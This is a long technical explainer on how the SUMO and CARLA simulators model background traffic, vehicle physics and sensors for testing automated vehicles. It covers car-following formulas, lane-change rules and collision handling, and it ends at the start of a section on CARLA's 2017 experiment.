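# SUMO and CARLA: how the two simulators model background traffic and how they are combined to test automated vehicles

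## Why tests of automated vehicles need simulated traffic

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver, on some or all roads. Developers test such vehicles on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation. The open-source simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) uses simple driver rules to move thousands of vehicles through a road network. CARLA, also open-source, uses a video game engine to simulate one or a few vehicles with realistic physics, and computes what their cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) would register. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) develops SUMO, whose full name is Eclipse SUMO, and has offered it since 2001, now under version 2 of the Eclipse Public License. Researchers at Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona released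 CARLA in 2017, with the code under the MIT licence and the graphical assets under a Creative Commons licence.

Engineers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle and the simulated vehicles around it background vehicles. The behaviour of the background vehicles determines much of what a tester can learn.

### How many miles would be enough

It is hard to judge whether an automated vehicle is safe by driving it and counting the crashes, because crashes are rare for the distance people drive. In the United States, 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to compare its death rate with that figure.

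Their simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal failure. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without such a failure, the probability of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the fleet needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

failure-free miles. For 95% confidence and the human death rate, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

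That is a lower bound, since a real fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock show that to estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers and the developer wants an 80% chance of proving it at 95% confidence, the distance is 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. The distance falls to 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, because these are more common than deaths.

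When the RAND report came out, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Road mileage can therefore be enough to compare injury rates if the fleet and the difference are both large. The distance is still too short for a statistically significant result on deaths, so Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes as a separate category. The comparison covers surface streets but not motorways. The miles also come from many software releases, so the total is rather indirect evidence about a version that has not yet been on the road, and splitting the miles by release weakens the statistics.

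A developer who wants evidence before release needs another source, such as simulation. Waymo's engineers, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. Developers can also cover far more distance in simulation than on roads. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (Kaur, Taghavi and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2019 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation.

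### A car cuts in

Simulated miles are useful only if the simulator adequately reproduces what the driving software would encounter in the real world. Kaur and colleagues list many requirements, from camera calibration to traffic lights. Most of them involve simulating a road, other road users who react, sensor readings, and a vehicle that moves as a real one would when the software applies the brakes.

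Which of these matters most depends on the part of the driving system under test. The traditional design is a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, including lane markings and the position, speed and direction of other cars. Planning decides where the ego vehicle should go next, which requires predicting what other road users will do (many engineers count prediction as a separate module). Control converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from this chain to end-to-end systems, in which developers train all the steps from camera image to planned motion together. Testers often cannot feed a ready-made list of objects into such a system, so a simulator without sensors is of little use for testing it.

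In an ordinary motorway event, the ego vehicle is in the overtaking lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a car doing 22 metres per second pulls out 15 metres ahead of it to pass a lorry. If the ego vehicle brakes at once and the other car holds its speed, a deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared is just enough to avoid contact. If the perception system takes one second to recognise the manoeuvre, the gap shrinks to 7 metres and the necessary deceleration rises to about 4.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking.

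SUMO can represent why this happens because it is a microscopic traffic simulator, which means that it moves each vehicle individually. A macroscopic simulator treats traffic as something like a fluid, in which 20 vehicles per kilometre moving at 100 km/h make a flow of 2,000 vehicles an hour. That is enough to predict a traffic jam, but the simulation contains no individual car that could cut in. A microscopic simulator stores a lane, a position and a speed for each vehicle. At every time step, which may be a second or less of simulated time, a car-following model sets each vehicle's speed from the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle in front. Another rule governs lane changes. In the example, the car closes on the lorry, would benefit from changing lanes, finds the gap acceptable and moves over, without anyone having scripted the cut-in. The same rules then make the vehicles behind the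 ego vehicle brake when it brakes.

SUMO does not reproduce delays in a vehicle's perception. Kusari, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing SUMO simulator for simulation based testing and validation of autonomous vehicles*, call it a two-dimensional simulator. When they connected driving software to it, the software received the exact position and velocity of each neighbouring vehicle. A planner can use this information, but a perception module has no sensor data to process.

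CARLA supplies this missing part. It draws the scene from the position of the ego vehicle's camera, with the lorry hiding half of the other car and, optionally, low sun or rain. It also computes how the vehicle's mass, brakes and tyres respond when the software requests 4.6 metres per second squared. CARLA has background vehicles too, but Kusari and colleagues observe that simulators of this type mostly serve small, repeatable scenarios, whereas SUMO can import the road map of a whole city and fill it with traffic. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, with CARLA for detailed sensor modelling and SUMO for large traffic flows. To simulate the entire cut-in, from the slow lorry to the response of the brakes, a tester can use co-simulation, which runs both programs together and exchanges vehicle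 positions between them at every time step. An official link between the two has existed since 2020.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test is a much easier way to test a planner. The tester gives the software a recording of a drive in which another vehicle cut in front of a human driver, then measures how far the software's planned path lies from the one the human took. The software's plan is never carried out, so even if it would have braked far too late, the next moment of the recording still shows the safe gap that the human driver kept.

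In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the software's plan and the next plan starts from the vehicle's new position, so small errors can build up. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven driving systems to examine how well open-loop and closed-loop tests agree. It compares each system's open-loop error, measured as the average distance from the human path, with its driving score from closed-loop runs in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of a route that the vehicle completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle or 0.70 for driving too slowly. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.89, with an open-loop error of 0.92 metres. Across all seven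 systems, the rank correlation between error and score was weak (−0.36) and, with so few systems, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Newer open-loop scores match closed-loop results more closely. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, and its ranking of eight systems was close to the closed-loop ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision record of the eight in the open-loop test but came fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attributed this to its caution, which lowers scores in closed-loop runs because it counts as slow driving. Eight systems is a small sample, and closed-loop tests also have drawbacks, since they take hours per system and their results vary between runs.

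Authors use "closed-loop" in different senses. *CriticalScenes* (2026) requires only that the planner's output affect how its own vehicle moves and the planner's next input. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) meets that condition because the simulator generates the ego vehicle's view as it drives, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths regardless of what the ego vehicle does. In the stricter sense, the ego vehicle's actions also change what the surrounding traffic does next. The stricter sense matters for the cut-in because when the ego vehicle brakes hard, a vehicle behind it has to brake too.

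### Scripts and continuous traffic

A tester can also arrange the cut-in deliberately. In a scripted scenario, the other car pulls out at a set moment, with a set gap and speed, and the tester repeats the run with gaps of 20, 15 and 10 metres. Geller and colleagues describe scenario-based testing as the research community's answer to the mileage problem, because testers construct dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. The runs are repeatable, and a failure is easy to trace. But someone has to choose relevant scenarios, which is hard. A script also tends to leave out traffic its author didn't think of. For instance, it may include the car that pulls out but not the van following close behind the ego vehicle.

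In continuous traffic, the tester sets only the road, the number of vehicles and the rules they follow. Encounters then arise on their own, including some that nobody would have thought of. But if simulated drivers are as careful as real ones, dangerous encounters are as rare in the simulation as on the road, and most of the computing time goes into simulating uneventful driving.

### Who drives the background vehicles

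Background vehicles can replay recordings, obey rules, or follow a learned traffic model. Such a model is a neural network trained on recordings or by driving against copies of itself. Some studies, such as *Driving is a Game* (2025), use all of these side by side.

Replay is the most faithful to real driving as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded driver did, but it can become very unrealistic once the ego vehicle does something else. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording by taking another turn, shifting sideways or changing its speed. With replayed traffic, at least one vehicle collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of the scenes. This figure is high because they selected scenes that would provoke a conflict, and it does not describe replay in general. But it shows that a planner's crash count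 can include collisions with cars whose drivers would have braked in reality.

Unlike replayed vehicles, those controlled by learned models react to the ego vehicle. In the same scenes, the average number of background vehicles at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle fell from 0.98 under replay to about 0.14 with the best models. When one of these models, SMART, controlled every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, the average was 0.0125. It was more than ten times higher when the ego vehicle moved independently on its altered path. A model that has learned to reproduce recordings can coordinate the vehicles it controls, but in a test it does not control the ego vehicle.

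Rules are the oldest of these methods, and SUMO's traffic runs on them. A car-following rule responds to any vehicle ahead, even in situations nobody has recorded, and an engineer can read and change its parameters. Its weakness is that it produces monotonous traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) describe traffic under one widely used rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, as predictable, cooperative and uniform. A planner that cannot change lanes scored 92 out of 100 on a standard set of mostly routine scenes with such traffic, but 42 on a set of unusual, hand-built scenes.

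Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the same planner in different kinds of traffic. They had trained it among copies of itself. Over 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction, it scored 59.5 out of 100 among such copies, 46.7 among rule-driven cars and 38.8 among replayed cars. In 1,000 randomly drawn scenes, the order was the same and the gaps were smaller (64.0, 58.8 and 53.1). Because the planner's score changed with the traffic around it, a score from simulation is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports what was driving the other cars.

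## SUMO, 2002 to now: roads, trips and the rules each vehicle follows

SUMO began as a tool for research on traffic itself. In *SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility)* (2002), Krajzewicz, Hertkorn and colleagues described version 0.7 and explained why they had written another traffic simulator. Many existing simulators, particularly commercial ones, were closed, so researchers could not examine their traffic models or add their own. It was also hard to compare models that came in different software. An open-source simulator let researchers replace one model with another and keep everything else the same.

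Version 0.7 had no graphics and ran from the command line, because the developers cared most about speed. On a 933 MHz PC it computed about a million vehicle movements per second, enough to simulate a city the size of Berlin. The feature list on the SUMO website gives a lower figure of up to 100,000 vehicle updates per second on a 1 GHz machine. Later additions probably account for some of the difference. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, report that updating the vehicles' speeds takes about a third of the computing time, while junctions and lane changes take the rest.

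### The road network

A SUMO network consists of edges, lanes, junctions and connections. An edge is a one-way stretch of road between two junctions, so a two-way street is a pair of edges. Every edge has one or more lanes, each with a speed limit and a list of the vehicle classes that may use it. A connection leads from one lane through a junction to a lane of the next edge, so a car can turn left only from a lane that has a connection to the left.

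A companion program, netconvert, builds the network from a map. Given a plain list of roads and the points where they meet, it first determines which roads have priority at each junction. It then works out which roads a driver can reach from each incoming road and divides these destinations among the lanes. If the map has no traffic light timings, netconvert generates plausible ones.

OpenStreetMap, the world map that volunteers maintain, is a convenient source because it covers many cities. It often lacks details that a simulation needs, such as which lane leads where, so netconvert has to infer them. OpenDRIVE, a file format for driving simulators that CARLA also reads, describes the curve and width of each lane much more exactly. Netconvert translates it into SUMO's edges and lanes.

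Imports from OpenStreetMap still go wrong sometimes. In *Simulation of Urban Mobility (SUMO)*, the notes to release 1.29.0 of 2 December 2026, Alvarez Lopez, Banse and colleagues list repairs to how netconvert reads turn restrictions, speed units and one-way streets, and how it recognises roundabouts. It is therefore worth checking the junctions on an imported map before testing a vehicle on it. In *SUMO*, an overview from 2011, Behrisch, Bieker and colleagues called SUMO's network model relatively coarse compared with commercial packages, and said that traffic engineers usually did not use it to evaluate real intersections.

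### Trips, routes and flows

The other main input is the demand, meaning the vehicles and where they are going. As SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* explains, a route lists every edge a vehicle will drive along. A trip gives only the first and last edge, and SUMO looks for the fastest path under the traffic conditions at the time of departure. A flow creates many vehicles with the same route or the same origin and destination. The user can space them evenly or have SUMO insert them at random, for instance with a fixed probability each second, so that the gaps between them vary from the start.

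For a whole city, planners often have only a table of how many vehicles travel from each zone to each other zone in an hour or a day. SUMO's od2trips program splits this table into individual trips. Other SUMO programs estimate routes from the share of drivers who turn each way at a junction, or from vehicle counts from detectors in the road surface. Behrisch and colleagues found that the detector method worked well on motorways with detectors at every entry and exit, but failed in inner-city networks, where vehicles can drive in circles and detectors are sparse.

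If every driver takes the route that is fastest on empty roads, they may all end up on the same street and congest it. SUMO's tools therefore compute routes, simulate the resulting traffic, and use the measured travel times to compute new routes, repeating this several times.

If the road is full or the requested speed would be unsafe, a vehicle waits outside the network past its planned entry time until there is room. An overloaded network can therefore contain noticeably fewer vehicles than expected from the demand file.

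Drivers also differ in how fast they want to go. SUMO gives each passenger car a multiple of the speed limit, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of drivers aim for 80% to 120% of the limit. If everyone wanted the same speed, the gaps between cars would stay constant for long periods and hardly anyone would have a reason to overtake.

### The Krauss model

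SUMO's default car-following model comes from Stefan Krauß, who set it out in full in his 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne. Drivers in this model go as fast as they can while still being able to stop behind the vehicle ahead if it brakes to a standstill.

Let v be the follower's speed, v_lead the speed of the vehicle ahead and g the gap between them. Both drivers brake with deceleration b. The follower also allows for a time τ (tau) before braking begins. Erdmann and Wagner write the safety condition as

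v² / (2b) + v·τ ≤ v_lead² / (2b) + g

The left side is the distance that the follower needs to stop, including the distance it covers during τ. The right side is the leader's braking distance plus the gap. Solving for the highest permissible v involves a square root:

v_safe = −b·τ + √(b²·τ² + v_lead² + 2b·g)

Square roots were slow to compute in the late 1990s, so Krauß simplified the condition. The difference between the two braking distances equals the difference in speed, multiplied by the average of the two speeds and divided by b. If one uses the current speeds for that average, the square disappears and the safe speed becomes

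v_safe = v_lead + (g − v_lead·τ) / ((v + v_lead) / (2b) + τ)

The fraction compares the gap with the distance the leader covers in τ seconds. If they are equal, the follower matches the leader's speed. The follower may go faster than the leader if the gap is larger, and has to go slower if it is smaller.

The safe speed is only one of the limits. The next speed is

v_next = min(v_safe, v_max, v + a·Δt) − σ·a·Δt·r

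where v_max is the highest speed the driver wants on this road, a is the driver's acceleration and Δt is the time step. The last term represents imperfect driving. In every step SUMO draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and subtracts an amount that depends on σ (sigma). The speed cannot fall below zero. The vehicle then moves forward by v_next·Δt.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind another travelling at 10. With τ = 1 second and b = 4.5 metres per second squared, the gap is 10 metres more than the leader covers in one second. The denominator is 25/9 + 1, or about 3.78, so the safe speed is 10 + 10/3.78, about 12.6 metres per second. The car's acceleration and the speed limit don't affect the result, assuming the limit is above 12.6, because both would allow a higher speed. With the default σ of 0.5 and an acceleration of 2.6, the random term subtracts up to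 1.3, so the new speed is between 11.3 and 12.6.

If the random term is zero and the leader keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to about 17.4 metres in that second. The next two safe speeds are 12.1 and 11.5 metres per second. The gap keeps shrinking, more and more slowly, towards 10 metres as the follower's speed falls towards 10 metres per second.

These are the main defaults for a passenger car:

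| Parameter | What it sets | Default |
|---|---|---|
| accel (a) | Acceleration the driver chooses | 2.6 m/s² |
| decel (b) | Hardest braking the driver plans for | 4.5 m/s² |
| emergencyDecel | Hardest braking physically possible | 9.0 m/s² |
| tau (τ) | Shortest time gap the driver wants | 1.0 s |
| minGap | Space left to the next car in a queue | 2.5 m |
| sigma (σ) | Driver imperfection, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
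| length | Length of the vehicle | 5.0 m |

Each vehicle can have its own values. All except sigma have a physical meaning, and researchers could in principle measure them. But Erdmann and Wagner suggest that researchers fitting the model to recorded traffic may do better to treat them as numbers to adjust until the results match.

### How SUMO's version differs from the formula

SUMO's default model now uses neither of the two formulas for the safe speed. Both treat braking as continuous, but a simulated car changes its speed only once per time step. With one-second steps, a leading car that brakes from 10 metres per second at 4.5 metres per second squared covers 5.5 metres in the first second and 1 metre in the second, a total of 6.5 metres, compared with 11.1 metres under the textbook formula.

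Early versions of SUMO used the square-root formula despite this mismatch. This caused no collisions, because a car could brake as hard as it needed to in an emergency. Erdmann and Wagner write that collisions appeared when the developers later limited braking to b. SUMO now adds up, step by step, the distance each car would cover.

The current code, in SUMO's *MSCFModel.cpp*, gives 13.3 metres per second for the example above, compared with 12.6 from Krauß's formula. If the leader brakes, the follower covers 13.3, 8.8 and 4.3 metres in successive seconds. Before rounding, these add up to 26.5 metres, which is the 20-metre gap plus the 6.5 metres the leader travels while braking. These figures apply if the 20 metres exclude minGap. If the 20 metres are the full distance between the bumpers, SUMO first subtracts the minGap of 2.5 metres, and the result is 12.5 metres per second.

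The developers also had to account for cars that brake at different rates. A follower can crash into its leader even if it has better brakes. Erdmann and Wagner give the example of a leader that brakes at 3 metres per second squared and a follower that brakes at 6. If the follower relies on its shorter braking distance, the cars' final positions can be safe even though their paths crossed while they were slowing down. To prevent this, SUMO computes the leader's braking distance as if the leader could brake at least as hard as the follower. As a result, the follower sometimes keeps a larger gap than it needs.

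SUMO also makes two smaller changes. When ordinary braking is not enough, a car may brake harder than b, up to emergencyDecel. (SUMO's *Safety* documentation page gives decel as the default for this limit, but the vehicle and car-following pages give 9.0 for passenger cars.) The random term also shrinks at very low speeds, so that it cannot keep a car from setting off. Below 2.6 metres per second, SUMO's *MSCFModel_Krauss.cpp* scales the term by the car's speed instead of its acceleration.

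### What a shorter time step does

SUMO's default time step is one second. According to its *Basic Definition*, steps can be as short as a millisecond, but shorter steps make the simulation take longer to run. Vehicles generally move more smoothly with shorter steps. They also enter the network and change lanes more readily, because SUMO checks more often whether they can.

A shorter step also makes drivers react faster, because by default every driver makes a new decision in every step. With a step of 0.1 seconds, they respond ten times a second. The 2002 paper called τ the driver's reaction time, but today's documentation defines it as the time gap the driver wants to keep. A separate setting, the action step length, makes drivers decide less often than the simulation advances. According to SUMO's *Car-Following-Models*, this is still not quite a human reaction time, because a driver whose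 turn has come responds to the traffic as it was one simulation step earlier, rather than a second earlier.

A shorter time step can also make braking sharper. In the worked example, SUMO's code with a step of 0.1 seconds computes a safe speed of 12.9 metres per second. A car travelling at 15 metres per second cannot slow to that speed in one step, so it brakes at the full 4.5 metres per second squared for about half a second. With a one-second step, it slowed by only 1.7 metres per second over that second. A tester who counts hard braking could therefore get different results from the same traffic model by changing the time step.

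The random term also changes, because it consists of ten small reductions per second instead of one large reduction, and the sum of the small ones varies less. The sigmaStep parameter can keep the random changes at one per second.

SUMO has two ways of moving a car during a step. The default, the Euler method, moves the car at its new speed for the entire step. The ballistic method uses the average of the old and new speeds. A car that brakes from 4.5 metres per second to zero in a single one-second step stops on the spot under the Euler method and after 2.25 metres under the ballistic one. The ballistic result is more realistic, and the documentation recommends the method for long time steps with models that assume continuous motion. For the Krauss model, however, the SUMO developer Jakob advised a user in August 2026 to keep the default, because most of the project's tests use it and the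 ballistic method still has known problems (*Choice of step-method and device.stationfinder*).

### The Intelligent Driver Model

SUMO offers sixteen car-following models. The main alternative to Krauß's is the Intelligent Driver Model, by Martin Treiber and colleagues. It computes an acceleration directly. In SUMO's *MSCFModel_IDM.cpp* the equation is

acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v_0)⁴ − (g_want / g)²]

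with a desired gap of

g_want = minGap + max(0, v·τ + v·(v − v_lead) / (2·√(a·b)))

Here v_0 is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and g is the full distance between the bumpers. On an empty road the last term of the acceleration vanishes, so the car starts from rest with acceleration a and accelerates less as it approaches v_0. Behind another vehicle, the driver compares the actual gap with the desired one, which grows with speed and becomes much larger when the car is closing in.

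For the two cars in the earlier example, g is 22.5 metres, including minGap. If the follower's desired speed is 20 metres per second, its desired gap is about 28.5 metres and it brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared. SUMO recalculates the braking rate every quarter of a second within a one-second step, because longer intervals are unsafe with this model. After one second the follower is travelling at about 13.1 metres per second, close to the result from SUMO's version of the Krauss model.

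The larger difference between the two models is that the Intelligent Driver Model has no safe speed that a driver must never exceed. According to a comment in SUMO's code, cars may occasionally come closer than minGap. The model also has no random term, which helps explain why Distelzweig and colleagues found traffic under it so predictable. EIDM, an extended version in SUMO, adds errors in the driver's estimates of gap and speed, and limits how abruptly acceleration can change.

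This model also affects lane changes. The documentation warns that with the default parameters, drivers change lanes only when the gap is very large. Before release 1.29.0, a bug could also leave cars blocking each other during lane changes.

### Changing lanes

A car-following model sets only a vehicle's speed within its lane. In the default lane-changing model, LC2013, vehicles change lanes for four reasons. A strategic change brings the vehicle into a lane from which it can continue its route, and a cooperative change makes room for another vehicle. Vehicles also change lanes to go faster, and they move back to the right where the rules require it. Each reason has its own parameter, so a tester can, for example, create drivers who overtake eagerly but never make room for others.

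A vehicle that has a reason to change lanes must also have safe gaps ahead and behind in the new lane. SUMO computes the required gap behind from the braking distances used in the car-following model. If a driver urgently needs to change lanes but cannot find a suitable gap, drivers in the neighbouring lane may adjust their speed to open one.

This makes the default drivers rather careful. In the motorway cut-in from the previous section, a car travelling at 22 metres per second pulled out 15 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30. With one-second steps, SUMO calculates a stopping distance of 115.5 metres for the ego vehicle, including the one-second headway, and 43 metres for the car. The car would therefore wait until the gap behind it was 72.5 metres, as long as SUMO treats the ego vehicle as an ordinary car with default parameters. The parameter lcAssertive divides the required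 gap, and would have to be raised from its default of 1 to between 5 and 6 to permit the cut-in at 15 metres. With the defaults, a tester will see overtaking but hardly any close cut-ins.

Under LC2013, a vehicle changes lanes instantly, moving from the middle of one lane to the middle of the neighbouring lane in a single time step. This does little harm in studies of traffic flow, but it matters a great deal in tests of an automated vehicle, whose software may use the first sideways movement to recognise a cut-in.

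SL2015 makes lane changes gradual by dividing each lane into narrow strips and giving vehicles a sideways position. The maximum sideways speed is 1 metre per second by default, so crossing a lane 3.2 metres wide takes at least three seconds. Vehicles can also straddle a lane marking or share a lane, for example when a motorcycle passes a queue of cars. Drivers aim to keep 0.6 metres of space to the side, but a pushiness parameter lets them squeeze closer. SL2015 does not work well with the ballistic method. SUMO also has a simpler option, without strips, that spreads an LC2013 lane change over several steps.

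### Right of way at junctions

When netconvert builds a junction, it records which connections cross or merge and which of them has priority. SUMO calls vehicles on conflicting paths foes. A vehicle without priority estimates when it would reach and clear the point of conflict and when a foe would get there. By default, it stops and waits unless at least one second would separate them.

On a busy main road such a gap might never come. Drivers therefore become impatient, and SUMO computes their impatience as

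impatience = max(0, min(1, base value + waiting time / 180 s))

The base value of impatience is normally 0, at which a driver goes only if nobody with priority has to slow down. As the driver waits, impatience rises and the driver accepts smaller gaps. After three minutes it reaches 1, and the driver takes any gap that does not lead to a collision, even if another vehicle has to brake as hard as it can. This produces some of the more demanding situations in default SUMO traffic, since an automated vehicle on the main road may have to brake for an impatient driver.

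Vehicles stop at red lights, and at yellow lights if they still can. They run a red light only if the tester allows it by setting how many seconds after the light turns red they will still drive through.

Testers can also give drivers a probability of ignoring vehicles that have right of way. The effect of this setting depends heavily on the time step, because SUMO makes a new random draw in every step. With a probability of 0.1 and one-second steps, the chance that a driver ignores such a vehicle at least once in five seconds is 41%. With steps of 0.1 seconds, SUMO makes fifty draws in the same period, and the chance rises to over 99%.

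### Why the traffic almost never crashes

The list of SUMO features that Krajzewicz and colleagues published in 2002 began with "collision free vehicle movement". They wanted to avoid crashes caused by flaws in the model rather than by traffic.

Krauß proved that his simplified formula keeps vehicles apart. The proof starts from a safe state, in which no vehicle exceeds its safe speed, and shows that the next state is safe too. It holds if the time step is no longer than τ and if no follower brakes harder than its leader can. The proof covers only vehicles that follow one another in a lane. A vehicle that enters the network or changes lanes could create an unsafe state, so SUMO needs separate checks for these cases.

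Each driver also knows exactly how far away the vehicle ahead is and how fast it is going. Sigma, which the documentation describes as driver imperfection, does not make this information less accurate and can only make a driver go slower than the safe speed.

Testers who want crashes have to loosen the rules. SUMO lists many ways to do so, including these:

| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| tau shorter than the time step or action step | Drivers follow too closely for how often they react |
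| apparentDecel below the true deceleration | Drivers behind underestimate how hard a vehicle can brake |
| driverstate device | Drivers misjudge the gap and speed of the vehicle ahead |
| lcAssertive above 1 | Drivers accept smaller gaps when changing lanes |
| jmDriveAfterRedTime above 0 | Drivers run lights that have just turned red |
| jmIgnoreFoeProb above 0 | Drivers sometimes ignore vehicles with right of way |
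| insertionChecks switched off | Vehicles can enter the road too fast or too close |

Erdmann and Wagner note that lowering apparentDecel works only when vehicles differ in braking ability, because SUMO raises the leader's assumed braking to the follower's level. An outside program can also force a crash through TraCI, the interface for controlling a running simulation, after switching off that vehicle's safety checks.

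Crashes produced in this way are not necessarily realistic. In 2011 Behrisch and colleagues wrote that microscopic traffic models could not yet compute safety-related measures. SUMO has since gained perception errors and outputs such as the time to collision, but Erdmann and Wagner still say it would take considerable work to turn these into a proper model of traffic safety. This is partly because researchers can record how a driver brakes but not how large the driver thought the gap was. A crash rate from SUMO therefore depends largely on the error settings the tester chose, unless someone has fitted those settings to data.

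Default traffic is still useful for tests. If the ego vehicle hits a car that was following SUMO's rules, the ego vehicle is more likely than the other car to have caused the collision. But such traffic rarely tests how the ego vehicle handles other drivers' mistakes, so a run without collisions is weak evidence that it would handle them well.

### Collisions and jams

By default, SUMO registers a collision when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below minGap, so two cars can "collide" 2 metres apart. The developers chose this because the gap should never become that small under the Krauss model, so any such case points to an error. Testers interested in real impacts can set collision.mingap-factor to zero, and SUMO then counts only vehicles that touch.

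SUMO does not detect collisions inside junctions unless the user switches on an additional check, which tests whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap. Jakob warned another user in 2021 that an overlap can also come from an error in the road map, such as a waiting position too close to crossing traffic, or from a bug in the model.

After a collision, SUMO "teleports" the vehicle behind, taking it off the road and putting it on the next edge of its route. This keeps traffic moving but removes any consequences the crash would have had. The user can instead choose to remove both vehicles or only print a warning. The user can also make the vehicles stand still for a set time first, so that a queue forms or other vehicles run into them. Collisions between vehicles and pedestrians only produce a warning by default.

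Jammed vehicles can disappear in the same way. In a dense network, cars sometimes block one another in a circle, so none can move. By default, SUMO teleports a vehicle that has been stuck for 300 seconds past the obstruction and returns it to the road where there is space. Without this rule, a single blocked junction could stop traffic across a simulated city. But many teleports usually mean that demand is too high or the map contains an error, and the travel times are then unreliable. In release 1.29.0, the routing tool duaIterate can reduce traffic when too many vehicles teleport.

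A car that vanishes from the lane ahead is a serious artefact in a test of an automated vehicle. The tester can lengthen the waiting time or switch the rule off, but the jam may then never clear.

### Release 1.29.0

Most of the changes in the December 2026 release are fixes and additions to the existing design. Alvarez Lopez and colleagues report that it runs a small urban scenario in 20% less time, but they do not give a figure for larger networks.

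The release also officially supports replaying recorded trajectories. A tester can load a file of vehicle positions over time and have SUMO move vehicles along them instead of applying a car-following model. Replay is useful for recreating an observed situation exactly, or for checking a car-following model against the drive it is meant to imitate. The usual drawback in a closed-loop test is that replayed cars do not react to the ego vehicle.

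### What SUMO leaves out

SUMO can simulate a whole city's traffic on an ordinary computer because it simplifies each vehicle. It leaves out the sensors that perception software depends on. Its vehicles have no steering wheel, tyres or suspension, and they follow the lane as a train follows a track. With the default lane-changing model, a vehicle's width affects only how it is drawn on the screen. The accel parameter describes how hard a driver chooses to accelerate, regardless of what the engine could do, and acceleration can jump between simulation steps.

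SUMO models slippery roads in a simplified way, by lowering the driver's target speed. When a road has a friction value of 0.5, where 1 is normal, SUMO multiplies the target speed by about 0.81. The function that does this leaves the vehicle's braking limits unchanged, so drivers can still brake as hard as on a dry road.

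## CARLA, 2017 to now: vehicle physics and simulated sensors

CARLA (Car Learning to Act) simulates parts of driving that SUMO leaves out, such as tyres, suspension, cameras and lidar. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) explained in *CARLA* that most research groups could not train and test driving software on real roads. Even one robotic car is expensive to equip and run, and a single car would not encounter enough rare situations. Some situations, such as a child running into the road, are also too dangerous to stage.

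Open-source racing simulators of the time, such as TORCS, had no pedestrians, junctions or traffic rules. Commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V had realistic cities, but researchers could change little in them, had few sensors to choose from and got no detailed feedback when a car broke a traffic rule. The CARLA team therefore built its own simulator on Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine, and employed digital artists to create buildings, cars and pedestrians that other researchers could reuse.

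### Server and client

CARLA runs as a server and one or more clients. The server computes the physics of the simulated world and renders the scene. A client, usually a Python script, sends commands to the server and receives sensor readings. The driving software under test connects through a client, so researchers can replace it without changing the simulator.

In the 2017 version, the client drove one car with five controls. Steering ranged from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and throttle and brake ranged from 0 to 1. The handbrake and reverse gear were either on or off. Other commands set the weather, the cameras, and the number of background vehicles and pedestrians.

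The software controls the pedals, and the physics engine computes the car's motion from the forces at the wheels, the grip of the tyres and the movement of the suspension. A SUMO driver can brake at exactly 4.5 metres per second squared, but in CARLA the software has to find the brake setting that produces this deceleration, and the car may skid. The team used the engine's standard vehicle model and adjusted its parameters for realism, but the paper reports no comparison with measurements from a real car. Users who need more detailed physics can connect CARLA to Chrono, an open-source physics simulator that can also model mud and sand, according to CARLA's overview of compatible software.

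The first background vehicles ran on a basic controller that followed the lane, obeyed traffic lights and speed limits, and made decisions at junctions. Pedestrians wandered around town using a map that rated each location and favoured pavements and marked crossings. Most stayed on these, but they could cross the road anywhere. If a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and soon added a new one elsewhere. In December 2019 the team added the Traffic Manager, a separate module for controlling background vehicles.

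### The 2017 experiment

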